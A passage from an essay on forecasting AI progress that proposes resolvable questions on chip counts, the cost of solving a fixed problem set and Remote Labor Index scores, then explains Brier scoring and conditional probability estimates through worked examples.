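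This version would not measure how many of the chips are in use or what the models running on them can do. Four times as many chips would count as two doublings even if they were running a chatbot that nobody needs.

**Price.** *At the start of 2030, the lowest cost of solving 80 per cent of a fixed set of 200 problems will be at most a quarter of what it was at the start of 2027.* A named independent tester would have to keep the problems secret, so that developers can't train on them, and run all the leading models at public prices. The forecast uses the cost of the whole test because a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them. The slowest price fall Epoch AI observed at a fixed level of performance was 9-fold a year, which would be more than 700-fold over three years, so a fourfold fall is a very low threshold. Even if prices only halved every year, they would fall eightfold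 over the same period.

This forecast could come true even if the best models stopped improving. A correct forecast also wouldn't show how much customers buy at the lower price, or whether the seller loses money on every answer.

**Paid projects.** *By 9 May 2028, an AI system will complete at least 82.6 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional's standard.* The threshold is twice the 41.3 per cent that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2, and the deadline is 18 months after that publication. A second doubling is impossible, because it would require 165 per cent. The people who run the index should grade the projects, not the company that sells the model. Extending the results of October 2025 and November 2026 to the deadline gives well over 90 per cent, whether the score rises in a straight line or the odds of success keep doubling at the same pace. But the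 remaining projects are probably harder, so a forecaster might reasonably give this a probability of 70 per cent.

This is the closest of the three to useful work, but it covers only the kinds of projects in the index. It also leaves out the time clients spend checking the results, and a system that passes could be too expensive to use.

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if AI reaches the threshold and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance to AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. For that he scores 0.86, while a forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25. A single question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the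 comparison with the baseline should cover many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same trend.

The question about impact should have its own unit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, includes a question on financial losses from cybercrime. For the economy, a forecaster could ask whether American GDP will grow by at least 4 per cent in 2030. The usual medium-run forecast is 2 per cent.

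It helps to ask for this probability twice, once assuming that AI passes the capability threshold and once assuming that it doesn't. Suppose Ada gives AI a 90 per cent chance of reaching 82.6 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in time. She gives fast growth a 10 per cent chance if it does and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, so her overall probability of fast growth is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 9.5 per cent. Bruno gives AI only a 15 per cent chance of reaching that score in time, but he gives fast growth a 40 per cent chance if it does and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. His overall probability is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 5, or about 10 per cent. Ada and Bruno would seem to agree if they were asked only about growth.
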